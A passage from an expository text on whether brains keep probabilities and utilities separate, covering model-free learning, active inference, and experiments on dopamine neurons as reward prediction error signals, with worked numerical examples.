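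For the blanket claim to follow, the argument would also have to assume that brains have no other way of choosing. That assumption looks false, because animals can sometimes respond to a change in an outcome's value before they have relearned the value of the action that produces it.

There is also evidence that people keep probabilities and utilities separate but don't combine them by calculating expected utility. *Prefrontal mechanisms combining rewards and beliefs in human decision-making* reports an experiment in which people made choices in an uncertain and changing environment. Their overall performance looked as though they were maximising expected utility with somewhat distorted probabilities. But their choices varied with those probabilities and utilities in ways that contradicted the theory, and the researchers found no neural evidence of the distorted probabilities. They favour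 a model in which people combine beliefs about the current state with expected rewards in another way, rather than by calculating expected utility.

A brain that departs from expected utility may still store probabilities separately from utilities. For example, an agent could score each lever by averaging the chance of winning and the size of the prize, measured as a fraction of 10 coins. Lever A, which pays 10 coins with probability 0.3, scores (0.3 + 1)/2 = 0.65. Lever B, which pays 5 coins with probability 0.6, scores (0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 0.55. The agent uses separate values for probability and prize size, yet it prefers A even though both levers pay 3 coins on average.

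### Saving computation

Schwarz explains why calculation is demanding using the example of a robot that has opinions and desires about just 50 independent propositions. These propositions can be true or false in 2⁵⁰ combinations. The robot would need over two quadrillion records to store a probability and a utility for each combination.

The shortcuts he describes next make these records more compact. If the robot cares about only 20 of the propositions, and how much it cares about each doesn't depend on the others, 40 utility records are enough. To store fewer probabilities, the robot can assume that the next state depends only on the present one. With 100 possible states there are 100¹⁰ possible histories of ten steps, but under this assumption the robot needs only 100 probabilities for the first state and 10,000 for each of the nine transitions. With all of these shortcuts, the robot still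 stores probabilities and utilities separately.

Storing learned values saves even more memory and computation. In a world with 100 states and ten available actions, a full table of transition probabilities has 100,000 entries, and the agent must still use them to plan. A table of Q-values has only 1,000 entries, and the agent chooses an action by finding the largest number in the row for its current state. This method helps to solve a puzzle in Schwarz's chapter on bounded rationality, though the chapter doesn't discuss it.

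The puzzle is how an agent can reliably choose the action with the highest expected utility without calculating. Suppose turning left is worth 7, turning right is worth 8, and working this out reduces the payoff by 0.5. An agent that turns right immediately gets 8, while one that calculates first gets 7.5. So calculating is the wrong choice for an agent that would turn right anyway, but that agent needs some reason other than luck to turn right.

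Schwarz answers that habits, plans and deference to orders can guide our choices with little computation. He suggests that we attach some value to acting out of habit, so brushing your teeth without thinking may maximise your expected utility. A stored Q-value would explain the same behaviour without assuming that you value habit. You might brush just because you learned a high Q-value for brushing on earlier mornings, and that value could be out of date.

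### Preferences without beliefs

Spurrett, in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, uses model-free learning to argue that something like desire could have evolved before anything like belief. Philosophers who write about the evolution of minds usually concentrate on belief, partly because a desire seems useless without a belief. If you want a biscuit, you won't go to the pantry unless you think there are biscuits there.

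Spurrett uses "preference" to mean a state that ranks the available actions given what the animal currently detects in the world and in its own body. Drinking, eating, resting and fleeing have very different benefits and drawbacks, so an animal needs a common scale to choose well between them. When the animal is dehydrated, actions that lead to water should rank higher. He thinks these preferences approximately represent expected utilities.

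He borrows a demanding standard for belief-like states from the philosopher Kim Sterelny. Such a state persists, draws on several kinds of information, and can influence more than one behaviour. An animal can use the state even when it can no longer sense what the state represents. A cockroach that runs when hairs on its head detect a gust of air doesn't meet this standard, because its running is a fixed response to a single cue.

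Spurrett calls model-free learning "a kind of existence proof". The learner ranks actions and gets better at choosing them without storing a model of what follows what. He concludes that preferences could have been useful before belief-like states existed.

He admits that the proof needs careful handling. A chess program may technically be model-free, but its programmers tell it where every piece is, so it never has to distinguish a bishop from a pawn by sight. Most such programs also have no body. He therefore adds an argument from anatomy. Animals use the same limbs for many purposes, and a dog cannot walk and scratch with the same leg at once. Its nervous system must resolve these conflicts somewhere before the muscles, and that is a natural place to rank actions.

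Experiments on eye movements suggest that some brains have such a ranking. Paul Glimcher and colleagues found neural maps of possible targets in which activity predicted where the eyes would move and correlated with the learned expected value of each target. This is good evidence that an expected value is present near the point of choice, but neurons elsewhere may have calculated that value from separate probabilities and utilities.

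Spurrett argues that detecting something isn't enough for belief, in reply to the objection that an animal must at least believe that it is thirsty or that there is water in front of it. Giant sea slugs eat almost any animal matter they encounter, including other sea slugs' eggs, but they don't eat their own eggs while laying them, because a hormone released during egg laying stops the mouth from moving. We can explain this without supposing that the slug has beliefs about its offspring.

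But the stored value contains information about the world. The learner that gave lever A a value of 2.11 after ten pulls was mistaken, since the lever's true average was 3. If someone secretly lowered the chance of a win, the learner's number would become wrong even if it valued coins as much as before. A pure desire wouldn't become wrong in this way. In this respect a Q-value resembles what the philosopher Ruth Millikan calls a "pushmi-pullyu" representation, which both describes a situation and directs the animal to act. Spurrett considers such combined states as an alternative starting point. He argues that an animal with several of them would still need some way to choose which one to act on, and that it could do this without preferences but would choose more efficiently with them.

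His argument can still hold despite this objection, because it requires only that the learner lack a belief it could store and use for other purposes. It establishes a possible order of evolution, which is all he claims. It gives no reason to think that human brains, which had a long time to acquire beliefs afterwards, still choose this way.

### Values in how we divide up possibilities

A learner can store values only for the states and actions it distinguishes. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that a person's rewards and Q-values do not contain all her values, because these distinctions are also part of what she values.

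Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks whether to have meat or dairy. She might eat something different if she asked instead whether to have spicy food. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still partly holds her old values and is ambivalent.

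The alternative is that a person's way of dividing possibilities merely reflects her goals. Aronowitz accepts this for some artificial agents, whose engineers choose categories to suit the rewards. A robot built to trim a hedge maze would represent the height of the hedges, while one that only had to find the exit could use a floor plan. People's categories also have other sources. In one study, French speakers watching videos were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when someone changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs of motion.

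This evidence shows that categories can have sources other than current goals. It is weaker evidence that they contain values, since nobody would say that French speakers care more about turning corners. Aronowitz knows of no experiment testing whether people's past values persist in their present categories, as Masha's seem to.

Another of her examples, with some invented numbers, shows how stored values can be accurate averages for the categories a learner uses and still serve the learner's goal badly. Hamza wants windows that are safe for birds. Suppose that a coated window kills one bird a year and an uncoated one kills nine, and that 60 per cent of double-pane windows and 50 per cent of single-pane windows are coated. If he compares only double with single panes, he will learn averages of 4.2 and 5 deaths a year and buy a double-pane window. If he had compared coated with uncoated windows,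 he could have reduced the deaths to one a year.

If Hamza consistently overlooks the coating, Aronowitz would describe him as ambivalent about birds, whereas the usual view is that he fully cares about them but reasons badly about windows. Her description is harder to accept if he overlooks the coating because he is in a hurry. Still, her argument makes a clean separation between probabilities and utilities harder to defend, because even an agent that stores them in different places needs a list of possibilities to attach them to, and its values may have influenced that list.

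### Writing preferences as probabilities

Model-free learning combines probabilities and utilities and stores only the result. Another approach seems to merge them from the start by expressing utilities as probabilities.

Planning as inference treats choosing an action as inferring what is probably true. One version introduces an imaginary event called success. For the walker, success is certain after a very comfortable stroll, has a probability of 0.8 after a comfortable one, and is impossible after a wet one. These probabilities are her utilities divided by 10. If the chance of rain is 0.3, success has a probability of 0.7 if she leaves the umbrella and 0.8 if she takes it. The planner then supposes that success has happened and infers which action probably led to it. If both actions were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she took the umbrella is 0.8/1.5, or 53 per cent.

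This calculation still keeps probabilities and utilities separate, even though none of its numbers is called "utility". A new forecast would change the 0.3, and a change in how much she likes a comfortable stroll would change the 0.8.

Active inference is a theory of the brain, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, in which an agent acts so as to bring about the observations it expects. Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues apply it to goal-directed decisions. The agent's goals become prior beliefs about what it will observe, and expected utility emerges as one consequence of a more general principle. *Decision, Inference, and Information* gives the conversion explicitly. The agent has a preferred distribution p*, which gives a high probability to the outcomes it wants, and the utility of an outcome o is

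u(o) = ln p*(o)

To turn the walker's utilities into such a distribution, we can raise e to the power of each utility and divide by the total, so that the results add up to 1:

| Outcome | Original utility | p* | ln p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very comfortable stroll | 10 | 0.881 | −0.13 |
| Comfortable stroll | 8 | 0.119 | −2.13 |
| Miserable wet stroll | 0 | 0.00004 | −10.13 |

The conversion has subtracted about 10.13 from every utility. Leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.7 × (−0.13) + 0.3 × (−10.13) = −3.13, and taking it has −2.13, so she still takes it by the same margin of 1.

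The walker has two probabilities for getting wet if she leaves the umbrella, 0.3 in her prediction and 0.00004 in her preferred distribution. She needs both, because if she used the preferred distribution to predict the weather, she would leave her umbrella at home and be confident of staying dry. For this part of the theory, writing utilities as logarithms changes the notation but still keeps probabilities and utilities separate.

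The full theory also changes some choices, because the agent values information as well as preferred outcomes. Suppose, a little artificially, that the walker finds out whether it is raining only if she leaves the umbrella. At a 0.22 chance of rain, leaving it has an expected utility of 7.8 and taking it has 8. Active inference adds the information she expects to gain by leaving it, −0.22 ln 0.22 − 0.78 ln 0.78, or about 0.53. The total for leaving it is then 8.33, so she leaves it. Multiplying all her utilities by ten would make the information too small to affect her choice, whereas it would not change what an ordinary expected utility maximiser chooses.

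Beliefs and preferences may also affect each other during inference. Friston and colleagues list an optimism bias as one consequence of their account. An agent with this bias has separate predictions and preferences, but its preferences partly shape its predictions.

An agent that converts utilities into probabilities can lose the separation between them if it keeps only the final result. *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (2010) proposes axioms for converting utilities into probabilities and back. The decision-maker starts with a probability distribution that describes its previous behaviour, and its utilities transform this into a new distribution. A common rule of this kind multiplies each action's initial probability by e to the power of its expected utility, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the walker was equally likely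 to leave or take her umbrella, and the expected utilities are 7 for leaving it and 8 for taking it, the new probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73.

An observer who knows the rule and both distributions can calculate that the expected utilities differ by 1, but he can't calculate the chance of rain. If her probability of leaving the umbrella later rises to 0.73, the forecast chance of rain may have fallen to 0.1, or she may mind getting wet less (a utility of about 6.7 for getting wet would have the same effect). If she kept only the new probabilities of leaving and taking the umbrella, she couldn't tell which had changed either.

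## Do dopamine neurons signal errors in expected utility?

The best-known evidence that brains learn values from rewards, as a model-free learner does, comes from neurons that release the chemical messenger dopamine. These neurons lie in the midbrain and send fibres to the frontal cortex and to the striatum, a deeper structure that helps select actions. They usually fire a few times a second, but some events cause a burst or pause lasting a fraction of a second. If this response is a reward prediction error, with rewards measured in utility, then the brain has the signal it would need to learn expected utilities without storing probabilities.

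### From the juice to the tone

Caplin and Dean's *Axiomatic Neuroeconomics* recounts the experiments that changed researchers' early view that dopamine simply registered reward. Wolfram Schultz and a colleague recorded from dopamine neurons while a thirsty monkey learned that a tone came shortly before some fruit juice. At first the neurons responded to the juice and ignored the tone. After the monkey had learned the connection, they responded to the tone instead of the juice. If the tone sounded but no juice came, their firing dropped below its normal level when the juice was due.

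In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that the error in temporal-difference learning behaves the same way. Suppose the juice is worth 1, the monkey can't predict when the tone will sound, and there is no discounting. Before learning, the tone has a value of 0, so it causes no error, and the juice causes an error of 1 − 0 = 1. After learning, the tone has a value of 1. Its arrival takes the monkey from a state worth about 0 to one worth 1, causing an error of 1. The juice then causes an error of 1 − 1 = 0, and if the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 − 1 = −1.

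On the model-free reading of this result, the tone comes to predict an amount of value, but not juice in particular. The review *The Dopamine Prediction Error* explains that the algorithm treats the reward as having a numerical value, which learning transfers to the cue (here, the tone).

### Probability and amount

To test how dopamine neurons treat uncertainty, Christopher Fiorillo, Philippe Tobler and Schultz (2003) showed two monkeys cues that predicted juice with probabilities from 0 to 1. The more likely the juice was, the more strongly the neurons responded to the cue and the less strongly they responded to the juice. Prediction errors should follow the same pattern. If the juice is worth 1 and comes with probability p, the cue should cause an error of p and the juice an error of 1 − p.

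The neurons also did something that this account doesn't obviously predict. Their activity rose gradually between the cue and the time of the reward, and it rose most when the probability was one half. Fiorillo and colleagues took this for a separate signal of uncertainty. But Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, showed that averaging over many trials could produce the same pattern. Dopamine neurons fire so slowly that they have much more room to speed up than to slow down. Suppose that negative errors appear in the firing at only a fifth of their proper size. A positive error of 1 − p occurs on a proportion p of trials, and a negative error of −p occurs on the rest, so the average at the time of the reward is

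p(1 − p) − p(1 − p)/5 = 0.8 · p(1 − p)

This average is 0.2 when p is 0.5, 0.15 when p is 0.25 or 0.75, and 0 when the outcome is certain. It is proportional to the variance of the reward, although no neuron in the calculation represents variance. In a temporal-difference learner, errors also move backwards from the reward towards the cue during learning, which spreads the average over the waiting period and makes it look like a ramp.

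Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz (2005) varied the amount of juice as well as its probability, and found that monkeys' dopamine neurons responded to cues according to both, not probability alone. In *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, Schultz (2010) summarises the result as a response that codes expected value, the sum of the amounts weighted by their probabilities. He adds that the response is scaled in units of standard deviation. When a gamble has two equally likely outcomes, the larger one is always exactly one standard deviation above the mean, however far apart the two amounts are. A neuron that scales its response perfectly would therefore respond equally to the larger outcome of any such gamble. This scaling needn't distort the learned value, because dividing every error from one gamble by the same number changes how fast the value moves but not where it settles.

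The monkeys in these experiments had seen the same cues many times before the recordings. In *Dopamine neurons learn relative chosen value from probabilistic rewards*, Lak, Stauffer and Schultz (2016) studied monkeys as they learned the values of new cues. In each session, two monkeys saw three new fractal pictures, one at a time. Each picture led to either 0.4 or 0.1 ml of juice. The chance of the larger amount was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, depending on the picture, so the pictures were worth 0.175, 0.25 and 0.325 ml on average. The monkeys had to learn these values from the juice they received.

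The 70 neurons responded to a picture in two stages. The first, between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds after the picture appeared, was the same for all three pictures and faded as they became familiar. The second, between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, was the same for all three at the start of the session and then came to differ in the order of their values. This difference was statistically reliable after the monkeys had seen each picture six times, although only 26 of the 70 neurons showed it individually. Responses to the juice also changed, with 0.4 ml causing a larger burst after a picture that rarely led to it.

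Lak and colleagues then fitted six learning models to the responses. The best model used the running-average update with a novelty term and a learning rate that depended on recent errors, so learning slowed as predictions improved. In a second experiment, the monkeys chose between pictures, and the neurons' response reflected the value of the chosen picture relative to the other. A prediction error could have this form if the monkey, before choosing, expected a value between those of the two pictures.

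### Measuring a monkey's utility curve

Expected value in millilitres is not expected utility, because utility need not be proportional to volume. There were already signs that dopamine neurons respond to how much a monkey values a reward, not just to its volume. According to *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates*, their responses shrink when the reward is delayed or has something bitter in it, and they follow a monkey's ranking of different kinds of reward. But a ranking doesn't measure how much better one reward is than another. Measuring that requires the method of lotteries, which Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014) applied to two rhesus monkeys in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*.

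The monkeys chose between pictures on a screen by looking at one of them. A picture with one horizontal bar meant a guaranteed amount of blackcurrant juice, and a higher bar meant more juice. A picture with two bars meant a gamble between two equally likely amounts. To find out what a gamble was worth to a monkey, the experimenters offered it against a guaranteed amount, which they raised on the next trial if the monkey chose the gamble and lowered if it didn't. They halved the adjustment whenever the monkey switched and doubled it after repeated choices of the same kind. They could usually stop after 15 to 20 trials, when the adjustments had become small enough. The final amount is the gamble's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed reward that the monkey likes exactly as much as the gamble.

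They built the utility curve by cutting it repeatedly in half. They set the utility of 0.1 ml at 0 and that of 1.2 ml at 1, which is allowed because the zero and the unit are arbitrary. On one day, the certainty equivalent of a gamble between these two amounts was 0.76 ml. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so 0.76 ml must also have a utility of 0.5. Next they offered a gamble between 0.1 and 0.76 ml. Its certainty equivalent was 0.57 ml, which therefore has a utility of 0.25. A gamble between 0.76 and 1.2 ml gave 0.85 ml a utility of 0.75. Four more gambles completed the day's measurements:

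| Juice (ml) | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 0.06 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.94 | 1 |

The curve is shallow at first, steep in the middle and shallow again at the end. Going from 0.10 to 0.32 ml adds only 0.06 to the monkey's utility, while going from 0.76 to 0.85 ml adds 0.25. The slope at each point is the marginal utility, meaning the utility of a little more. Where the slope is increasing, a monkey should prefer a gamble to a sure amount equal to its average, and where the slope is decreasing, it should prefer the sure amount. Both monkeys behaved this way, taking risks in a gamble between 0.1 and 0.4 ml and avoiding them in a gamble between 0.9 and 1.2 ml.

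A curve drawn through a set of choices will fit those choices, so Stauffer and colleagues tested the curves on 12 gambles that they had not used to construct them. The curves predicted the gambles' certainty equivalents well, even after the researchers removed the part of the prediction that came from the average amount of juice. They repeated the whole measurement on 14 days with one monkey and 15 with the other, and averaged the results.

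### Dopamine and marginal utility

After measuring the utility curves, they recorded from 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys received the results of gambles without having to choose. In each of the three gambles, the larger amount was 0.15 ml above the average. If the neurons signalled errors in millilitres, they would respond equally to all three wins. The table compares the error in millilitres with the error in utility, calculated from the measurements above by drawing straight lines between the points. For the gamble between 0.5 and 0.8 ml, for example, the utilities are about 0.19 and 0.61, so the expected utility is 0.40 and a win is 0.21 better than expected. The last column gives the size of the response in the first monkey's neurons, relative to how much their firing varied.

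| Gamble (ml) | Error after a win, in ml | Error after a win, in utility | Size of dopamine response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 or 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 or 1.2 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.6 |

The response was about twice as large for the middle gamble, where the curve is steepest, and the second monkey's neurons showed the same pattern. This pattern doesn't match the utility errors exactly, and one day's curve is only a rough guide. But it clearly doesn't fit a response that measures volume or one scaled by standard deviation, since either should be equal for the three wins. Stauffer and colleagues note that the neurons they recorded did not adapt to each gamble as those in the 2005 experiment had, and suggest that the wider range of rewards may explain why.

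They also measured the responses of 37 other neurons to unexpected juice in 12 different amounts. Because the monkey was expecting nothing, the error in utility was the utility of the juice, so the responses plotted against the amount should have the shape of the utility curve. The responses matched the curve, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.97 in the two monkeys.

They then tested whether a learner could use these responses to learn what gambles are worth. A gamble between 0.5 and 0.8 ml and one between 0.1 and 1.2 ml both yield 0.65 ml on average, but the second has the higher expected utility on the measured utility curve (0.5 against about 0.4). When the researchers gave a temporal-difference model the recorded dopamine responses as rewards, it learned a higher value for the second gamble. The monkeys also preferred that gamble, and their dopamine neurons responded more strongly to its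 picture.

Like the square-root learner in the lever example, this model averages rewards already measured in utility. *The phasic dopamine signal maturing* (Schultz, Stauffer and Lak, 2017) accordingly calls the dopamine response a "utility prediction error signal". The paper adds that stimulating monkeys' dopamine neurons with light makes them learn values and biases their choices, which is evidence that the signal influences learning and choice rather than merely accompanying them.

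The evidence is weaker for disappointments. The neurons fired less when the monkeys received the smaller amount, but across the whole population the size of the drop was not significantly related to the lost utility. The neurons may have too little room to slow down. Stauffer and colleagues estimate that their range is about five times as large for positive errors as for negative ones. Or the monkeys may have treated a smaller reward than expected as a loss, to which a utility curve measured only with gains doesn't apply. Both main sets of gambles also used a probability of one half, chosen because people distort it least. The experiment therefore provides a lot of evidence about how the signal depends on utility but little about how it depends on probability.

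How much a monkey values juice also varies from moment to moment, which an average curve doesn't show. *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task* describes an experiment in which monkeys bid for juice. The winner of this kind of auction pays a randomly drawn price instead of the bid, so it is best to bid what the juice is worth. The monkeys' bids for the same amount of juice fluctuated, and their dopamine responses fluctuated with the bids.

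### Testing every prediction-error account at once

To find a prediction error in a recording, a researcher normally has to assume how rewarding each outcome is and what the animal expected. Caplin and Dean object that this tests the assumptions together with the theory. The test might reject a real prediction-error signal because the researcher guessed the animal's expectations wrongly, or accept some other signal because different quantities often rise and fall together. Caplin and Dean simulated a published experiment and found that the prediction errors from two learning rules and the plain amount of reward were almost indistinguishable when plotted over time.

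Their solution is to borrow the method of von Neumann and Morgenstern, who asked what choices must be like if any utility function is to fit them. Caplin and Dean ask what a signal must be like if any assignment of rewards and expectations is to make it a prediction error. They consider lotteries with known prizes, and a signal that the experimenter measures when the subject receives a prize from a lottery. Three conditions must hold:

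- If one prize causes a larger signal than another when both come from the same lottery, it must do so for every lottery that could produce both.
- If a prize causes a larger signal when it comes from one lottery than from another, the same must be true of every other prize that both lotteries could produce.
- Prizes that the subject was certain to receive must all cause the same signal, however good they are.

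When there are only two prizes, any signal that meets the three conditions can be written as a function that increases with the reward received and decreases with the reward predicted. With more prizes, this representation requires further conditions.

Two rival accounts of dopamine fail the test. If the signal measured how rewarding an outcome is, regardless of expectations, a certain gain of $5 would cause a larger signal than a certain loss of $5, which would violate the third condition. If it measured surprise, winning $5 would cause a larger signal than losing $5 when the chance of winning was 1 per cent, but a smaller one when the chance was 99 per cent, which would violate the first condition.

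Rutledge, Dean and colleagues (2010), in *Testing the Reward Prediction Error Hypothesis with an Axiomatic Model*, applied the test to people in a brain scanner. Activity in the striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex, the amygdala and the posterior cingulate cortex met the conditions. Activity in the anterior insula did not, so no prediction-error model can account for it. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that this area responds to something like the salience of an outcome. Its failure is reassuring because it shows that the test can reject a signal. But a scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, and it is uncertain how these relate to dopamine.

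*Phasic Dopamine Release in the Rat Nucleus Accumbens Symmetrically Encodes a Reward Prediction Error Term* (Hart, Rutledge and colleagues, 2014) measured dopamine itself, using six carbon-fibre electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, of four rats. One lever gave four food pellets with probability 0.75 and one pellet with probability 0.25, and the other lever had these probabilities reversed. Four pellets caused a larger signal than one in all 12 comparisons, two per electrode. The same prize caused a larger signal after the poorer lever in 10 of 12 comparisons, again two per electrode. When the rats knew how many pellets were coming, the signals for four and one did not differ consistently. Unlike the firing of the neurons, the dopamine concentration rose about as much for positive errors as it fell for negative ones.

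A signal can pass this test without being an error in expected utility. The predicted reward must be a single number for each lottery, but Caplin and Dean point out that equating this number with the mathematical expectation of the rewards is a further, more specific hypothesis. A learner that responds more to disappointments than to wins, like the one that valued lever A at 1.76 instead of 3, would pass. Its error is always higher for a win of 10 than for a loss, higher after a lever it values less, and 0 when the payoff is certain. But its choices between gambles showed that its values are not the expectations of any utility function.

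### Many predictions instead of one

Distributional reinforcement learning aims to learn the whole distribution of returns, meaning how likely each total of future reward is, rather than just the mean. It does this by using many optimistic and pessimistic learners at once, though each alone seems a flawed way to find an average. Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos introduced a modern version for artificial systems in 2017.

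In the form that researchers have applied to dopamine, each cell has its own value and its own pair of learning rates, α⁺ for positive errors and α⁻ for negative ones. What matters is the proportion τ = α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻). A cell with τ below one half is pessimistic, and one with τ above one half is optimistic. For a lever that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing, the upward and downward pushes balance when

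p · τ · (x − V) = (1 − p) · (1 − τ) · V

Five cells with different proportions would settle at the following values for levers A and B and for a lever that always pays 3 coins:

| τ | Lever A (10 coins, probability 0.3) | Lever B (5 coins, probability 0.6) | Certain 3 coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5.63 | 4.09 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 7.94 | 4.66 | 3 |

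The middle cell has the same value for both levers, but the values across the group are more spread out for the riskier lever, so the group as a whole distinguishes them. With enough cells, an observer who knew each cell's τ could reconstruct the chances of the different payoffs.

Dabney, Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional Code for Value in Dopamine-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this pattern in recordings from mice. In one task, the mice received one of seven amounts of liquid, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, without knowing which to expect. Each dopamine neuron's response switches from a pause to a burst at a particular amount. The neurons switched at different amounts, whereas they should all have switched at the same amount if they used the same prediction. Those that needed a larger reward to switch also tended to respond more steeply to positive errors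 than to negative ones, as optimistic cells should. From these differences, the researchers reconstructed a distribution of rewards that resembled the real one.

Schultz and colleagues argued in 2017 that dopamine neurons' prediction-error responses differ only in degree, so a small group of neurons, or even one, conveys the full signal. On the distributional account, these differences carry information. They could instead arise because cells differ in how they turn the same error into firing, but the match between where a cell's response reverses and how asymmetrically it responds to positive and negative errors is evidence against this.

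If dopamine teaches cells about the distribution of rewards, their activity should reflect that distribution. Adam Lowet and colleagues (2025), in *An Opponent Striatal Circuit for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, recorded from the striatum of mice that had learned to associate odours with rewards. They varied the mean and variance of the rewards independently, and used different odours for the same distribution, so that they could distinguish a response to variance from a response to the mean or to a particular odour. They found neural activity that reflected variance across odours. Of two classes of striatal cell, named D1 and D2 after their dopamine receptors, D1 cells mainly reflected the upper part of the distribution and D2 cells the lower part. Destroying the dopamine supply disrupted the information about the distribution but left the information about the mean intact, which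 is hard to explain if dopamine's main job is to maintain the mean.

Margarida Sousa and colleagues (2025), in *A Multidimensional Distributional Map of Future Reward in Dopamine Neurons*, found that dopamine neurons in mice differed in how steeply they discounted delayed rewards as well as in how they responded to amounts. From less than half a second of the neurons' activity after a cue, the researchers could map how much reward was likely to come and when. The times on this map were related to when the mice began to prepare for the reward.

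These results weaken the idea that the brain keeps only one number for each option, because information about probability seems to survive learning. But these are probabilities of amounts of reward, not of events in the world, because outcomes are converted into utilities before the probabilities are learned. Suppose that a cue leads to apple juice 30 per cent of the time, to blackcurrant juice 30 per cent of the time and to nothing otherwise, and that both juices are worth 10. The learned distribution contains a 60 per cent chance of 10. If the animal stops valuing apple juice, the correct distribution has a 30 per cent chance of 10, but nothing in the old one indicates that half of the 60 per cent was apple juice.

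Amounts of reward are outcomes too, so an agent that stores their probabilities has some of what separate probabilities and utilities provide. If it knows that lever A pays 10 coins with probability 0.3 and later becomes more cautious, it can take the square root of the 10 and calculate the new expected utility without pulling the lever again. In one of the simulations by Sousa and colleagues, an animal with a map of amounts and delays could adapt to changes in its internal state in this way. This works when the agent changes how it values different amounts or delays of the same reward, but not when it changes how it values one kind of outcome while still valuing another, previously equal one as before.

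### Prediction errors or causes?

Some neuroscientists doubt that dopamine signals reward prediction errors at all. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Release Conveys Causal Associations*, propose that animals learn by looking backwards from rewards. A forward-looking learner asks how often juice follows a tone. Their learner asks how often a tone came before juice, and whether that is more often than one would expect from how common tones are. If an animal hears 100 tones and gets juice after 50 of them, and never gets juice otherwise, the forward probability is 0.5 but the backward probability is 1. The animal can calculate one from the other using Bayes' rule:

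P(juice | tone) = P(tone | juice) · P(juice) / P(tone) = 1 × 50/100 = 0.5

where P(juice) and P(tone) stand for how often each occurs. On this account, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. The account often predicts the same responses as a reward prediction error, so Jeong and colleagues looked for cases in which the two differ. In one, mice received drops of sugar water at random times. A prediction-error learner should come to expect some reward in that place, so that each drop becomes slightly less surprising. The dopamine response to the drops grew instead.

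A learner that works backwards and then uses Bayes' rule must track how often things happen, separately from how good they are. If dopamine serves this kind of learning, the most famous evidence for learning without probabilities instead supports the view that probabilities are learned separately.

Lechen Qian and colleagues (2025) reply in *Prospective Contingency Explains Behavior and Dopamine Signals during Associative Learning*. They trained mice to expect a reward after an odour and then added extra rewards between the trials. For some mice the extra rewards came without warning, while for others a second odour preceded them. Counting how many rewards follow the first odour doesn't distinguish the two cases. If there were 30 rewards, all preceded by the first odour, and 30 more arrive without it, the proportion of rewards it precedes falls from 1 to 0.5 whether or not the second odour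 precedes the new ones. But the mice's licking and dopamine response to the first odour declined only when the extra rewards came without warning. Qian and colleagues report that neither the traditional measure of contingency nor the full model of Jeong and colleagues, which is more elaborate than this count, explains the difference.

A temporal-difference learner can explain this result, given a suitable description of the time between trials. The response to an odour is the increase in value from waiting to having smelled the odour. Unannounced rewards make waiting more valuable, so the increase is smaller. When a second odour announces the rewards, the learner assigns much of their value to that odour instead. The explanation depends on how the animal represents the waiting period, which nobody can observe directly. But recurrent neural networks that Qian and colleagues trained to predict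 rewards developed similar representations without anyone designing them.

The experiment is a good reason to prefer prediction errors to this particular causal model, but it doesn't explain the growing response to random rewards. In *Explaining Dopamine through Prediction Errors and Beyond* (2024), Samuel Gershman and colleagues concede that the original theory is probably too simple. Dopamine ramps up as animals approach a reward, responds to sights and movements, and influences which action an animal takes. They argue that suitably generalised prediction errors can account for all three, but that other findings seem to need a different kind of explanation. Caplin and Dean warned in 2008 that a theory with enough adjustable parts can fit almost any recording, which applies to generalised prediction errors as much as to their rivals.

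### The same signal from separate parts

Even if the sceptics are wrong and the dopamine response is a perfect error in expected utility, it wouldn't follow that the brain lacks separate probabilities and utilities. A prediction error depends on a prediction, and dopamine neurons would send the same signal whether that prediction was a stored average or had just been calculated by multiplying probabilities by utilities.

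The new pictures in the experiment by Lak and colleagues show how hard the two are to tell apart. Imagine one monkey that stores a running average of the utilities it has received. Another keeps a count of how often each picture has led to each amount, remembers how much it likes the two amounts, and multiplies. After n presentations of a picture, k of which led to the larger amount, the second monkey's prediction is

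(k/n) · U(0.4 ml) + (1 − k/n) · U(0.1 ml)

which is the total utility received so far divided by n. This is exactly the running average. With a learning rate of 1/n, the monkeys make the same prediction on every trial, and so have the same prediction errors. (The learning rate in the best-fitting model wasn't exactly 1/n, but a monkey that gives more weight to recent outcomes when it estimates the probability would match that as well.) The recordings show that values follow the frequency of past rewards, and both monkeys would have values that do.

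The utility curves leave the same question open, since Stauffer and colleagues say their data can't show that dopamine neurons are the original source of the brain's utilities. Their monkeys also placed sensible values on gambles whose amounts changed from day to day, which a table with a separate entry for each picture couldn't do. The monkeys may have worked out each gamble's value from the two amounts and the equal odds, or they may have learned a general rule linking the heights of two bars to a value, which would be enough when the odds never change.

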